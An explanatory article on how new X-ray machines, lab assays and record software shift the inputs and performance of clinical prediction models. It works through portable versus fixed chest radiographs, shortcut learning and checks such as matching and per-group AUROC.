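# Moving clinical AI models to new imaging equipment and new record systems: portable and fixed chest X-rays, and electronic health record migration

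## What a change of equipment or software does to a clinical model

A clinical model is a program that uses a patient's images or records to estimate how likely that patient is to have a disease or suffer an event such as death in intensive care. It learns from past data, which depend on the machines and software that produced them, and hospitals replace both from time to time. Suppose a hospital trains a model to find pneumonia on X-rays from the fixed machine in its radiology room, then runs it on X-rays from portable machines wheeled to the bedside. The beam now usually crosses the chest from front to back instead of back to front, so the same lungs look different on the X-ray and the model may score them differently. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, describes a real case in which a model that predicted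 intensive care deaths from laboratory tests and vital signs suddenly lost accuracy when the record software changed from CareVue to MetaVision. The new software recorded even identical measurements in a subtly different way.

### Inputs, scores and alerts

A clinical model takes inputs, such as the pixels of an image or a patient's age, heart rate and latest blood results, and returns a score. The score is often a predicted risk between 0 and 100%. The hospital picks a decision threshold, and the software raises an alert for every patient who scores above it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should be based on medical rather than statistical considerations. In their example, a model estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. A threshold of 10% means that surgeons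 accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a woman who has cancer and needs it.

In an invented example, 20 of 100 patients have the disease that a model is meant to detect. The model gives each patient one of four scores, and the hospital sets the threshold at 20%.

| Predicted risk | Patients | With the disease | Without the disease | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
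| 5% | 40 | 2 | 38 | no |
| 10% | 30 | 3 | 27 | no |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 14 | yes |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 | yes |

*Prevalence* is the share of patients who have the disease, here 20%. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease for whom the alert goes off, here 15 of 20, or 75%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the disease for whom it does not go off, here 65 of 80, or 81%. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. It is perfect in this table, which never happens in practice. Of the 40 patients with a predicted risk of 5%, 2 (5%) have the disease, and the other rows match too.

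The AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Twenty sick and 80 healthy patients make 1,600 pairs. The sick patient has the higher score in 1,340 of them, counting a tie as half, so the AUROC is 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all the ovarian model's risks by 100 would not change its AUROC, although doctors following the model would then advise against advanced surgery even for a woman almost certain to have cancer.

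### The same patient, different data

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data a hospital uses it on. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* defines it as a difference in the joint distribution P(X, Y) between the two, where X is the inputs and Y is the outcome to predict. The shift may be harmless, and finding out requires measuring its effect on the model.

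To isolate the part that equipment plays, it helps to add a quantity that nobody observes. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, write Z for the true anatomy of the patient and treat the image X as an imperfect measurement of it. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) has the same idea in the form x = f(z), with a change of scanner as a change in f. Let Z stand more broadly for the patient's actual state, blood chemistry included, and let T stand for the technology: the machine, its settings, and the software and codes that process and store the result. Then, apart from random noise,

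X = f(Z, T).

When a hospital replaces T, X can change while Z does not, and the score, which the model computes from X alone, can change with it. Across all patients, if the choice of technology does not depend on who the patient is, the inputs are distributed as

P(X) = Σ P(X | Z, T) · P(Z),

where the sum runs over all patient states. Technology-induced shift changes the first factor, P(X | Z, T). A change of patients alters the second, P(Z). The hospital has only X to look at, and X can move for either reason.

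The effect of T is easiest to see when Z is held fixed by measuring the same patients twice. Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, did this with CT scans. The study processed each raw scan with two reconstruction kernels, the filters that turn scanner data into a picture, one soft and one sharp. A detection model then measured 155 lung nodules in both versions. The average difference in diameter was only 0.27 mm, but 8 of the nodules crossed the 6 mm or 8 mm threshold at which the recommended follow-up changes. In a larger set, 12% of nodules between 6 and 10 mm changed category, and none above 10 mm did. Changing the kernel did not affect the model's confidence that it had found a nodule. Simulated cuts in radiation dose, which add noise, lowered that confidence, mostly for small nodules, but did not affect the measured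 size. These results come from a single model, but they suggest that image quality should not be treated as a single scale from low to high.

### Technology, population, behavior

In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) sort the causes of dataset shift into changes in technology, changes in population and setting, and changes in behavior. Changes in technology include new devices, new coding systems, new record software, and even routine updates that redefine a variable without notice.

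A change in the patient population can make a model unreliable even when the software stays the same. In April 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital switched off an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because it was raising false alarms. The alert came from Epic Systems, a maker of record software. COVID-19 had changed who the patients were, which changed the link between fever and bacterial sepsis.

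Behavior covers what clinicians, patients and administrators do. For example, doctors documented more sepsis when payers began to reimburse it differently. Finlayson and colleagues also cite work in which the time of the order was more important to a predictive model than the result for up to 86% of laboratory tests. A hospital that starts ordering such a test routinely for everyone can raise risk scores even if no patient gets sicker. Behavior fits the notation less well than the other two groups because it determines which parts of Z anyone measures, and when.

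### A new test that changes what a value means

Troponin is a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle. Older troponin tests came back positive almost only in heart attacks, whereas the newer high-sensitivity tests can be positive in many conditions. Finlayson and colleagues list this change among their examples of new technology. According to *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin*, a high-sensitivity test must be able to measure troponin in at least half of healthy people. Suppose a model trained on results from the older tests has the input "troponin detectable, yes or no". In its training data, "yes" nearly always went with a heart attack. After the switch to the newer tests, the input could be "yes" for half of healthy people.

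In *High-sensitivity troponin in the evaluation of patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome*, Shah, Anand and colleagues (2018) ran an older and a high-sensitivity test on the same blood samples at ten Scottish hospitals, which is close to the ideal experiment. The older test reported only values above 40 or 50 ng/L, depending on the site. The new one had upper limits of 16 ng/L for women and 34 ng/L for men. Of 10,360 patients with a raised value, the older test had missed 1,771, and 83% of those were women. Only about a third of the newly found patients had the classic kind of heart attack, which is caused by a blocked artery. The new positives therefore differ in kind from the old ones, and a model that treats them alike will misjudge them. The units can also differ. *Determination of high sensitive cardiac troponin I 99th percentile upper reference limits* gives whole nanograms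 per liter as the recommended form for the new tests and nanograms per milliliter, with up to three decimals, for the older ones, so the same concentration can arrive as 40 or as 0.040.

In October 2021, three Scottish hospitals switched from a high-sensitivity test for troponin I to a high-sensitivity test for troponin T, a related protein. They kept the rule that a patient below 5 ng/L is at low risk, which is a very simple clinical model with one input and one threshold. In *Impact of switching high-sensitivity cardiac troponin assays on risk stratification*, Li, Boeddinghaus and colleagues (2026) found that the share of patients the rule labeled low-risk fell from 57.3% to 17.6%, and the share whom doctors sent home after one test fell from 47% to 30%. These were different patients in successive years, so the patient population was not strictly fixed, but a drop of that size is hard to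 attribute to the patients. The rule was more cautious with the new test. Among patients it labeled low-risk, 0.2% had a heart attack, a heart-failure admission or a cardiovascular death within a year, compared with 0.8% before, but it also led to more repeat testing.

A change of equipment can alter the outcome a model predicts as well as its inputs. *High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin and the Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* reports that introducing a high-sensitivity test increased diagnoses of the classic heart attack by 11% and of chronic heart-muscle injury by 43%. If a model predicts recorded diagnoses, anyone who checks it after such a change is comparing its predictions with diagnoses made by a different standard from those in its training data.

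### Why the causes are hard to tell apart

Hospitals seldom change equipment without something else changing too. Castro and colleagues describe a hypothetical prostate cancer model trained on scans from a high-resolution research scanner, mostly of younger men, and then used on older men scanned with ordinary machines. Image quality and patients change together, and the model may have learned to treat image quality itself as a predictor of cancer. The same problem is inherent in bedside X-rays, because staff use portable machines for patients too ill to go to the radiology room.

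A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. In *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) note that a powerful model can learn the clinical significance of which machine took a chest X-ray. They do not consider this cheating, since radiologists also want to know who ordered the film and why, but what the model has learned no longer holds when the machines change. Finlayson and colleagues describe a hip-fracture model that relied on scanner model, scanner brand and the date of the order. Its performance dropped significantly when researchers compared only patients who matched on these factors. A study of chest X-rays at Mount Sinai in New York raised a similar concern about pneumonia models.

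Comparisons between hospitals also mix the effects of equipment with other differences. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) tests models across two large chest X-ray collections that differ in both technology and population, and it is unknown whether they also differ in behavior. In *The silent trial* (2022), Kwong, Erdman and colleagues ran a kidney-imaging model on live patients without showing clinicians its output. Performance fell, but the patients' ages, the affected side and the image processing had all changed since training.

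Soliman argues that monitoring a model's output can reveal a fall in performance without revealing whether the scanner or the mix of patients is to blame. The label stored with the image may not help either. Scans that differed measurably all had "STANDARD" in the field for the reconstruction kernel. The cause matters because it determines which correction will work. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), automatic methods that correct for a new scanner work well for that problem but fail when disease prevalence has changed.

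### Worse ranking, wrong risks, misplaced threshold

Whatever the cause, a model can fail by ranking patients less accurately, giving wrong risk estimates, or using a threshold that is too high or too low. The 100 patients from the table can illustrate each failure.

Suppose that after a change of machine, four sick patients in the 90% row move to the 5% row and four healthy ones take their place. Each row has as many patients as before, and the predicted risks still add up to 20 cases, the true number, but the AUROC has fallen from 0.84 to 0.65. To detect this, the hospital must compute the AUROC on patients from the new equipment whose true diagnosis it knows. Relabeling the scores could correct the top row, by changing 90% to 50%, but the four sick patients would still be among those with the lowest scores. The hospital has to fix the inputs or the model itself, for instance by correcting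 a wrongly mapped field or by retraining.

If the new machine instead halves every score, the patients stay in the same order and the AUROC is still 0.84, but the model now predicts 10 cases where there are 20. Comparing predicted with observed frequencies at each level of risk reveals this problem, called miscalibration. Rescaling the scores, here by doubling them, corrects it without retraining the model.

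With the scores halved and the threshold still at 20%, only the top row triggers an alert, and sensitivity falls from 75% to 45%. Lowering the threshold to 10% would restore exactly the old alerts, but clinicians who read the risks themselves would still see figures half as large as they should be. A threshold can also be wrong without miscalibration. Some imaging models give a score that nobody interprets as a risk, so there is nothing to calibrate, but a shift in the scores still changes how many patients the hospital recalls. A well-calibrated model can also have the wrong threshold for the place where it is used. When Van Calster and colleagues asked clinicians from different countries about the ovarian model, the clinicians gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. In all these cases, a hospital can check the threshold in use by measuring sensitivity and specificity on data from the new equipment,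 and can correct the problem by moving the threshold.

A good AUROC after a change of equipment or software is only weak evidence that a model still works well. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) warn in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* that new scanner hardware or an update to image-processing software can shift the measures that matter in the clinic even when the model's AUROC does not fall.

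## Tracing how portable and fixed X-ray machines make different images

Portable and fixed X-ray machines can differ at every step of producing a chest image for an AI model. X-rays spread out from a small source, pass through the patient and strike a detector, which measures how much radiation arrives at each point. Lung is mostly air, so it lets more radiation through than bone or fluid does. Software turns the measurements into a grayscale picture for the radiologist, and more software shrinks that picture for the model.

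### Direction, distance, posture and breath

In the radiology room, the patient normally stands with the chest against the detector while the beam enters through the back (posteroanterior, or PA). At the bedside, the detector usually goes behind the patient and the beam enters from the front (anteroposterior, or AP). The heart lies toward the front of the chest, so in an AP image it is farther from the detector and casts a larger shadow. The Radiology Masterclass teaching page *Chest X-ray Quality* adds that the source is often closer to the patient for an AP image, which enlarges the shadow further.

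The magnification of an object is

M = source-detector distance / (source-detector distance − object-detector distance).

This example uses a heart 14 cm wide in a chest 28 cm wide, with the widest part of the chest always 12 cm from the detector. The distances in the table are illustrative, but radiographers also used 100 cm for AP and 180 cm for PA in *Serum LDH*, a study of children with COVID-19.

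| View | Source to detector | Heart to detector | Heart in image | Chest in image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, PA | 180 cm | 8 cm | 14.7 cm | 30.0 cm | 0.49 |
| AP from the same distance | 180 cm | 16 cm | 15.4 cm | 30.0 cm | 0.51 |
| Portable, AP | 100 cm | 16 cm | 16.7 cm | 31.8 cm | 0.52 |

The usual limit for a normal heart is a ratio of 0.5, so this patient's heart looks normal on the fixed radiograph and enlarged on the portable one. Reversing the beam accounts for about two-thirds of the change in the ratio. Moving the source closer widens the heart's image by more than a centimeter, but it widens the chest's image too, so it has less effect on the ratio. *The Usefulness of Magnification of the Heart Shadow in Chest Radiography* (2010) compared the same kinds of image and found that a sitting AP radiograph at 180 cm was closer to the standard PA radiograph than a supine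 AP radiograph at 100 cm.

Radiologists allow for this. According to Radiology Masterclass' *Chest X-ray Anatomy*, a ratio below 50% is normal on either view, but confirming an enlarged heart takes a PA image. A model trained only on fixed radiographs has had no chance to learn such a rule. Radiology Masterclass' *Anterior-posterior (AP) image* shows one patient whose heart looks large on the AP image and normal on the PA image. The AP image was also lordotic, meaning the patient was leaning backward. This exaggerates the heart's size too, so the pair does not isolate the effect of beam direction.

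Portable chest X-rays can be taken from farther away than 100 cm. For upright, cooperative patients, the American College of Radiology's *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Portable (Mobile Unit) Chest Radiography* allows 40 to 72 inches (102 to 183 cm), preferably close to 72. The Reading Hospital School of Health Sciences protocol *Portable Chest (Erect)* (2022) specifies 72 inches. Augusta University's *Concerns Associated with the use of Mobile Radiographic Systems* notes that the distance is hard to measure at the bedside and that staff have to align the tube and detector by hand, so the actual distance may differ. Magnification can therefore vary from one portable radiograph to the next, even on the same machine.

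The patient's posture changes the anatomy itself. For fixed radiographs, the American College of Radiology's *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Chest Radiography* calls for a standing patient, whereas unresponsive patients at the bedside may lie flat or half sit. Lying flat changes how the lung's blood vessels look, according to *A Guide to Mobile Chest X-rays for Thoracic and Cardiac Care*, from the manufacturer Carestream. Gravity also pulls free fluid around the lungs to the bottom of the chest when a patient stands. When the patient lies flat, the fluid spreads along the back and can look like a faint haze over the whole lung.

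The College recommends a full breath for both kinds of radiograph, but a breathless or unconscious patient may not be able to take one. If the patient in the example breathes in less deeply and the chest is 1 cm narrower, the ratio on the portable radiograph rises from 0.52 to 0.54.

### Power, exposure time and scatter

The voltage across the X-ray tube, measured in peak kilovolts (kVp), determines how penetrating the beam is. At lower voltages, ribs stand out more against the lung. The American College of Radiology recommends 120 to 150 kVp for fixed radiographs of adults, but 70 to 100 for portable ones without a grid. *Enhanced visualization of mobile chest X-ray images in the intensive care setting* (Targett, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2022) used images collected in an English hospital with a mobile unit that ran at 74 to 90 kVp.

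Mobile units also tend to have weaker generators, which need more time to deliver the same dose. During a longer exposure, the heart and lungs can move more and blur the image. The College limits exposures to 40 milliseconds for fixed PA radiographs but accepts 100 milliseconds for portable radiographs of adults. Modern mobile units may need much less time. ECRI's *Evaluation* of one Shimadzu model lists a 32-kilowatt generator, which at full power could deliver even the largest exposure in Targett and colleagues' images in about 30 milliseconds. A hospital should check its own exposure times before assuming that its portable images are blurrier.

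Many fixed machines end the exposure automatically once the detector has received the intended dose. According to *Efficacy of a new detector automatic exposure control in portable anteroposterior chest*, portable systems have generally lacked this control, so staff set the exposure in advance. If they set it too low, the image is noisy.

Scatter affects contrast more. Some X-rays change direction in tissue before they reach the detector, which adds haze to the image. Suppose 2 units of direct radiation arrive behind the lung and 1 unit behind the heart. If 3 units of scatter also reach each place, the detector measures 5 and 4, and the contrast drops from 2:1 to 1.25:1.

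An anti-scatter grid is a set of thin strips in front of the detector that absorb X-rays arriving at a slant. Its ratio is the height of the strips divided by the gap between them. For fixed radiographs, the College recommends a grid of at least 10:1, preferably 12:1, or a technique that removes as much scatter. *High-ratio grid considerations in mobile chest radiography* (Scott, Gauntt and colleagues, 2012) reports that mobile units often have no grid, or a low-ratio one that is poorly aligned. A poorly aligned grid also blocks useful radiation and loses much of the gain in contrast. The Reading protocol reserves the grid for patients who measure at least 30 cm from front to back. Under such a rule, a single machine produces two kinds of image, depending on the patient's build.

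Some manufacturers replace the grid with software that estimates the scatter and subtracts it. Targett and colleagues tested one such product, Trueview, on 30 portable radiographs. They processed each raw exposure twice, once with the X-ray manufacturer's software and once with Trueview, and six doctors scored the results. The doctors preferred Trueview for bones, tubes and the region behind the heart, but had no preference for the lungs. Trueview's maker took part in the study, so the preference deserves some caution. But because both versions came from the same exposure, the study isolates the effect of the software, as Soliman's CT study does. A model might still score the two versions differently for the lungs, even though the doctors had no preference there.

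### From raw signal to stored image

Hospitals use two types of digital detector. In computed radiography (CR), a plate stores the image until a laser reads it, while in direct digital radiography (DR) the detector produces an electronic signal immediately. Either type can be used with a fixed or mobile machine. According to the American College of Radiology's *ACR–AAPM–SIIM–SPR Practice Parameter for Digital Radiography*, software then fills in bad pixels and corrects for uneven sensitivity across the detector. Most systems then take the logarithm of the signal to produce a "For Processing" image.

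The logarithm makes differences in overall exposure easy to remove. Since log(2E) = log 2 + log E, doubling the exposure adds the same constant to every pixel, and later steps can subtract it. Scatter is harder to remove because it adds to the signal before the logarithm.

More software then turns the "For Processing" image into the "For Presentation" image that radiologists read. It finds the range of pixel values that contains anatomy, adjusts contrast, sharpens edges and reduces noise. If it picks the wrong range, the whole image comes out too light, too dark or washed out. Its settings depend on the body part, view and patient size that the technologist selects at the machine. For portable chest radiographs, manufacturers also offer their own versions of edge enhancement and noise suppression to make catheters easier to see.

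The College notes that because of this processing, images can look alike over a wide range of exposures while differing in noise. A radiologist's opinion that the new machine's images look fine is therefore weak evidence that a model will work the same way on them as on the old machine's images.

The machine stores the result in DICOM, the standard file format for medical images. DICOM's *Modality Specific Modules* allows two grayscale conventions. The lowest pixel value is white under MONOCHROME1 and black under MONOCHROME2. If a data feed does not account for the difference, the model can receive an inverted image. The file may also contain a lookup table, which the radiologist's workstation applies to set the final brightness and contrast. Older systems applied the table before storing the image. If a hospital replaces such a system and its data feed does not apply the stored table, the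 model receives a different image from the one the radiologist sees.

### Text, borders and shrinking

X-ray images also contain marks and borders that are not anatomy. Staff must mark the patient's left or right side, and software blacks out the area outside the beam, leaving borders whose shape depends on how the operator framed the patient. Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020) note in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* that portable machines may print "PORTABLE" or "SEMI-UPRIGHT" on the image. Such marks can be the same across a whole hospital. For *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019) averaged 10,000 radiographs from each of four large collections. The average image from a Spanish hospital had a visible artifact in the top left corner. The distribution of pixel brightness also differed between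 the collections, although two American ones were similar. Patients and hospitals differed too, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference between images came from equipment.

The last step is to fit the image to the model's input. The models in *TorchXRayVision* (2021), an open-source library for chest X-ray research, take images of 224 × 224 or 512 × 512 pixels. The library rescales brightness using the range of values the file format allows, rather than the darkest and brightest pixels in each image, to avoid boosting contrast arbitrarily. This works only if the software has the right range. Suppose a new machine produces 12-bit values, from 0 to 4,095, but the data feed treats them as 16-bit values, which run to 65,535. All the pixels then fall in the darkest sixteenth of the scale, and the model receives a nearly black image.

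Shrinking an image removes fine detail but keeps large shapes. If the image covers a width of 43 cm and the model's input is 224 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 1.9 mm. A thin catheter may disappear, but the 2 cm difference in heart width between the fixed and portable radiographs in the example still spans about ten pixels. A large "PORTABLE" marker may also remain, blurred but recognizable.

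### Why the machine also marks severity

All these differences would arise even if hospitals assigned patients to machines at random. But hospitals choose the machine for clinical reasons, so the choice is also a clue to how ill the patient is and what doctors have just done. The College's reasons for a portable radiograph include critical illness, life-support devices and a condition that rules out transport. Doctors may also need one to check for a collapsed lung right after a procedure or to confirm the position of a device during surgery.

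Janizek and colleagues draw a causal graph for pneumonia in which the disease affects the image by two routes. It changes the lungs, which changes the image. It also causes symptoms that influence which department sees the patient, and so which machine takes the image and from which side. Adding the effects of posture and breathing gives a third route:

- disease → changes in the lungs → image
- disease → severity → choice of machine → image
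- disease → severity → posture, depth of breath, tubes and wires → image

A model meant to detect pneumonia should rely on the first route, but it can also learn from the other two, and researchers have found models that do. Painting over the word "PORTABLE" removes one trace of the machine, but the heart still looks enlarged, the contrast is still weaker, and the patient's posture is still visible.

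In the notation X = f(Z, T), where Z is the patient's actual state and T the technology, the images from one type of machine have the distribution

P(X | T) = Σ P(X | Z, T) · P(Z | T).

The last factor, P(Z | T), describes which patients the machine serves. When a hospital replaces an old portable machine with a new one on the same ward, this factor stays about the same, so the shift is mostly technological. Moving a model from the radiology room to the bedside changes both factors.

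The link between machine and disease can reverse. Sicker patients are generally more likely to get AP radiographs, so disease should be more common in those images. But in the Stanford collection that Janizek and colleagues used for training, 2.1% of AP images had a pneumonia label, compared with 3.9% of PA images. A model that learned this pattern would lower its pneumonia scores for AP images, which is the wrong direction at a hospital where pneumonia is more common in AP images.

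The view also does not reliably identify the machine. Staff in the radiology room can take an AP radiograph of a seated adult who cannot stand, so an analysis that uses AP and PA views to separate portable from fixed images will count some fixed radiographs as portable.

Imaging the same patients on portable and fixed machines within a short time would separate the effect of the machine from the effect of how sick the patients are. But this works only for patients well enough to be taken to the fixed machine, which excludes those for whom bedside imaging matters most. Targett and colleagues processed the same raw exposure in two ways, which works for patients of any severity but tests only the software.

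### What to record for each machine

Before transferring a model, a hospital should list every machine that will supply it with images. *Typical and Local Diagnostic Reference Levels for Chest and Abdomen Radiography Examinations*, from Dubai, includes a useful example, a table of settings for each X-ray room. Settings on fixed machines can vary both within and between rooms, so the list should give ranges rather than single values. In one of the Dubai rooms, the distance for upright patients varied from 115 to 195 cm, and grid ratios differed between rooms.

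Part of the inventory can come from the metadata in the DICOM files, though many of the relevant fields are optional.

| What to record | Where to look in the image file | What the file may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Make, model, software version, fixed or mobile | Manufacturer, model and software fields | Whether the unit is mobile; match serial numbers to the equipment list |
| View and posture | View Position, Patient Orientation Code Sequence | Optional fields |
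| Distance | Distance Source to Detector | Optional, and hard to measure at the bedside |
| Voltage, current, exposure time | KVP and exposure fields | Often optional; confirm automatic or manual control with staff |
| Grid | Grid type, with ratio and focal distance | Details are optional; ask when staff use the grid |
| Detector | CR or DX image type, Plate ID | Calibration history |
| Image processing | Acquisition Device Processing Code | The meaning of the code; ask the manufacturer |
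| Grayscale | Photometric Interpretation, bit depth, lookup table | Whether the data feed applies them |
| Text, markers, borders | Burned In Annotation | The wording and position; inspect a sample |
| Depth of breath | No positioning field | Inspect a sample |
| Wards and patients served | Not in the positioning or exposure fields | Use the record system |
| Cropping, rescaling and shrinking | Not in the original file | Check the code of the data feed |

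Some fields need care even when they are filled in. DICOM's *Information Object Definitions* (2024) includes an estimated magnification factor, but it is a single number for the whole image, and the heart and chest wall are magnified by different amounts. The factor depends on the distance from source to patient, which the standard measures to the table or detector housing. With a loose detector behind a patient in bed, the manufacturer or operator decides how to define that distance.

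Grid fields may also need interpretation. DICOM provides the value NONE for an image without a grid, and the code list in FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data, includes "virtual grid", meaning scatter-correction software. A hospital that records only whether a physical grid was present would miss when someone turns this software on. Processing codes are specific to each manufacturer, so the same code on two brands of machine does not imply the same processing. The flag for burned-in text is a required field in DICOM's *Information Object Definitions* (2022), but it records only whether such text is present, not whether it is a "PORTABLE" marker.

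The hospital should also keep a sample of "For Processing" images from each machine, because most archives hold only the finished pictures. The American College of Radiology notes that some users already store "For Processing" images, for example to process an earlier chest image the same way as a current one. If engineers still have access to both the old and new software, they can run both on the same stored exposures and compare the model's scores.

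## Finding out whether a chest X-ray model relies on the machine

A chest X-ray model relies on the machine if the same patient, in the same condition, would get a different score on different equipment. Hospitals can rarely image the same patients on both portable and fixed machines, so researchers use indirect tests. They check whether software can recognize the machine from the image, measure accuracy separately on portable and fixed X-rays, and compare sick and healthy patients who were imaged on the same equipment and had similar care. They also vary how common the disease is in each source of training data, and test the model at a hospital that supplied none of that data.

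### What the machine alone can achieve

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 100 portable radiographs from 40 sick and 60 healthy patients, and 100 fixed ones from 5 sick and 95 healthy patients. The model recognizes the type of machine but has learned nothing about lungs, so it gives every portable radiograph a risk of 40% and every fixed one a risk of 5%.

The 45 sick and 155 healthy patients make 6,975 pairs. In 3,800 of them (40 × 95), the sick patient had a portable radiograph and the healthy one a fixed radiograph, so the sick patient has the higher score. In 2,875 pairs, both patients had the same type of radiograph, so their scores tie. In the remaining 300, the healthy patient has the higher score. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.75. Among the portable radiographs alone, or the fixed ones alone, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

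For any model that can only tell two machines apart, and gives the higher score to the machine with more disease,

AUROC = (1 + a − b) / 2,

where a is the share of sick patients imaged on that machine and b is the share of healthy patients imaged on it. Here a is 40/45 and b is 60/155. A hospital can calculate this baseline from its own records before it looks at any model. If a model's AUROC is not much higher, it is poor evidence that the model has learned anything about the disease.

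Checking calibration would not expose the problem, because 40% of patients with portable X-rays really are sick, as are 5% of the others. The failure would appear in an intensive care unit where every X-ray is portable. The model would give every patient there a risk of 40%, and with a threshold of 20% it would raise an alert for all of them.

### Recognizing the machine

The Mount Sinai pneumonia study mentioned earlier, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), used 158,323 radiographs from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the radiographs from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland, and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana.

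Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. The metal markers that staff use to show left and right were a strong clue, but the network could identify the source without them. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Cropping out the corners would therefore not hide the source. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that COVID-19 models still learned to use differences between data sources when trained on images cropped to the lungs.

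Another network had to distinguish portable radiographs taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department. It classified all 6,254 test images correctly. Zech and colleagues later looked through the images by hand and found the reason. The wards used Konica Minolta machines, and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The Fujifilm images carried distinctive text, and the archive stored them with an inverted grayscale, so that air looked white.

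A model that can recognize the machine may gain little from it. Among Mount Sinai patients with portable X-rays, 41.1% of those on the wards had pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those in the emergency department, and the wards supplied 93% of the images. The formula above therefore gives an AUROC of only 0.51 for a model that uses the department alone. Recognizing the hospital system was far more useful. Zech and colleagues ranked the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, ignoring the images, and got an AUROC of 0.861.

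Janizek and colleagues show why it also helps to examine the model's score. In the Stanford collection, a network could identify both the view (AP or PA) and the patient's sex almost perfectly from the image. They then trained a second network to predict view and sex from the pneumonia model's score alone. It predicted the view much better than chance, but not the sex. Pneumonia was nearly twice as common in PA images as in AP images but almost equally common in men and women, so view would have helped the model predict pneumonia, while sex would have added little.

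This test needs a baseline too, because even a perfect pneumonia detector would give higher scores on the machine whose patients have pneumonia more often. In the invented example, someone guessing the machine from a perfect detector's output would reach an AUROC of 0.675. A hospital can remove this effect by running the test only on patients without pneumonia, since a perfect detector would give them all the same score. If their scores still predict which machine was used, the model is responding to something other than pneumonia. That could be the machine, tubes, posture or another illness.

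### Separating the groups

Zech and colleagues trained one pneumonia model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested each on images it had not been trained on. The AUROCs in the table show how much pooling data from different hospitals can inflate a model's measured performance.

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
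| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals' X-rays scored 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on each hospital's X-rays separately. Much of the pooled score came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, which doesn't help a doctor at either hospital. Pooling also made false alarms look rarer. With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases in each test set, the model correctly cleared 71% of patients without pneumonia in the pooled set, but 45% at Mount Sinai and 23% at NIH.

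The same arithmetic applies to portable and fixed radiographs within one hospital, so validation reports should give the AUROC for each. But if a model adds 10 percentage points to every portable score, separate AUROCs won't reveal the shift, which causes more false alarms among patients imaged on portable machines. The hospital should therefore also compare sensitivity and specificity between the two groups at the same threshold.

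A model's errors can suggest that it relies on the machine. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) examined which images were hard for a model trained on the NIH collection. AP images were over-represented among the hard images of healthy patients and the easy images of sick ones. A model biased toward predicting "sick" on AP images would produce this pattern, but so would one that does poorly on AP images of healthy people. The pattern is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish the cause.

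### Matching sick and healthy patients

Even among portable radiographs, machines and patients differ. Matching accounts for this by pairing each sick patient with a healthy patient who resembles them in everything recorded except the disease. If the model's AUROC stays about as high on the matched patients, the matched variables cannot explain its performance.

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, applied this to 23,557 hip radiographs from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture. This is the hip-fracture model mentioned in the first section. A network could identify the scanner model from the image with an AUROC of 1.00, the manufacturer with 0.98, and fractures with 0.78. The researchers then kept the 207 test images with fractures and selected about as many without fractures in four different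 ways.

| How they chose the images without fractures | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
| Also matched on scanner, department, order priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

In the last comparison, the model did no better than chance. Hospital variables alone had predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the predictions. A check limited to age and sex, which many researchers would consider sufficient for a validation study, would not have revealed a problem.

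The result does not show how much of the loss was due to the scanner, because the last step matched on several hospital variables at once. The model's design may also have made it more likely to rely on shortcuts. To save time, Badgeley and colleagues reduced each image to the ten numbers that captured most of the variation between images, and the model of scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. A small fracture line could easily be lost in this reduction, even though information about the scanner remained. The training set also contained only 572 images with fractures.

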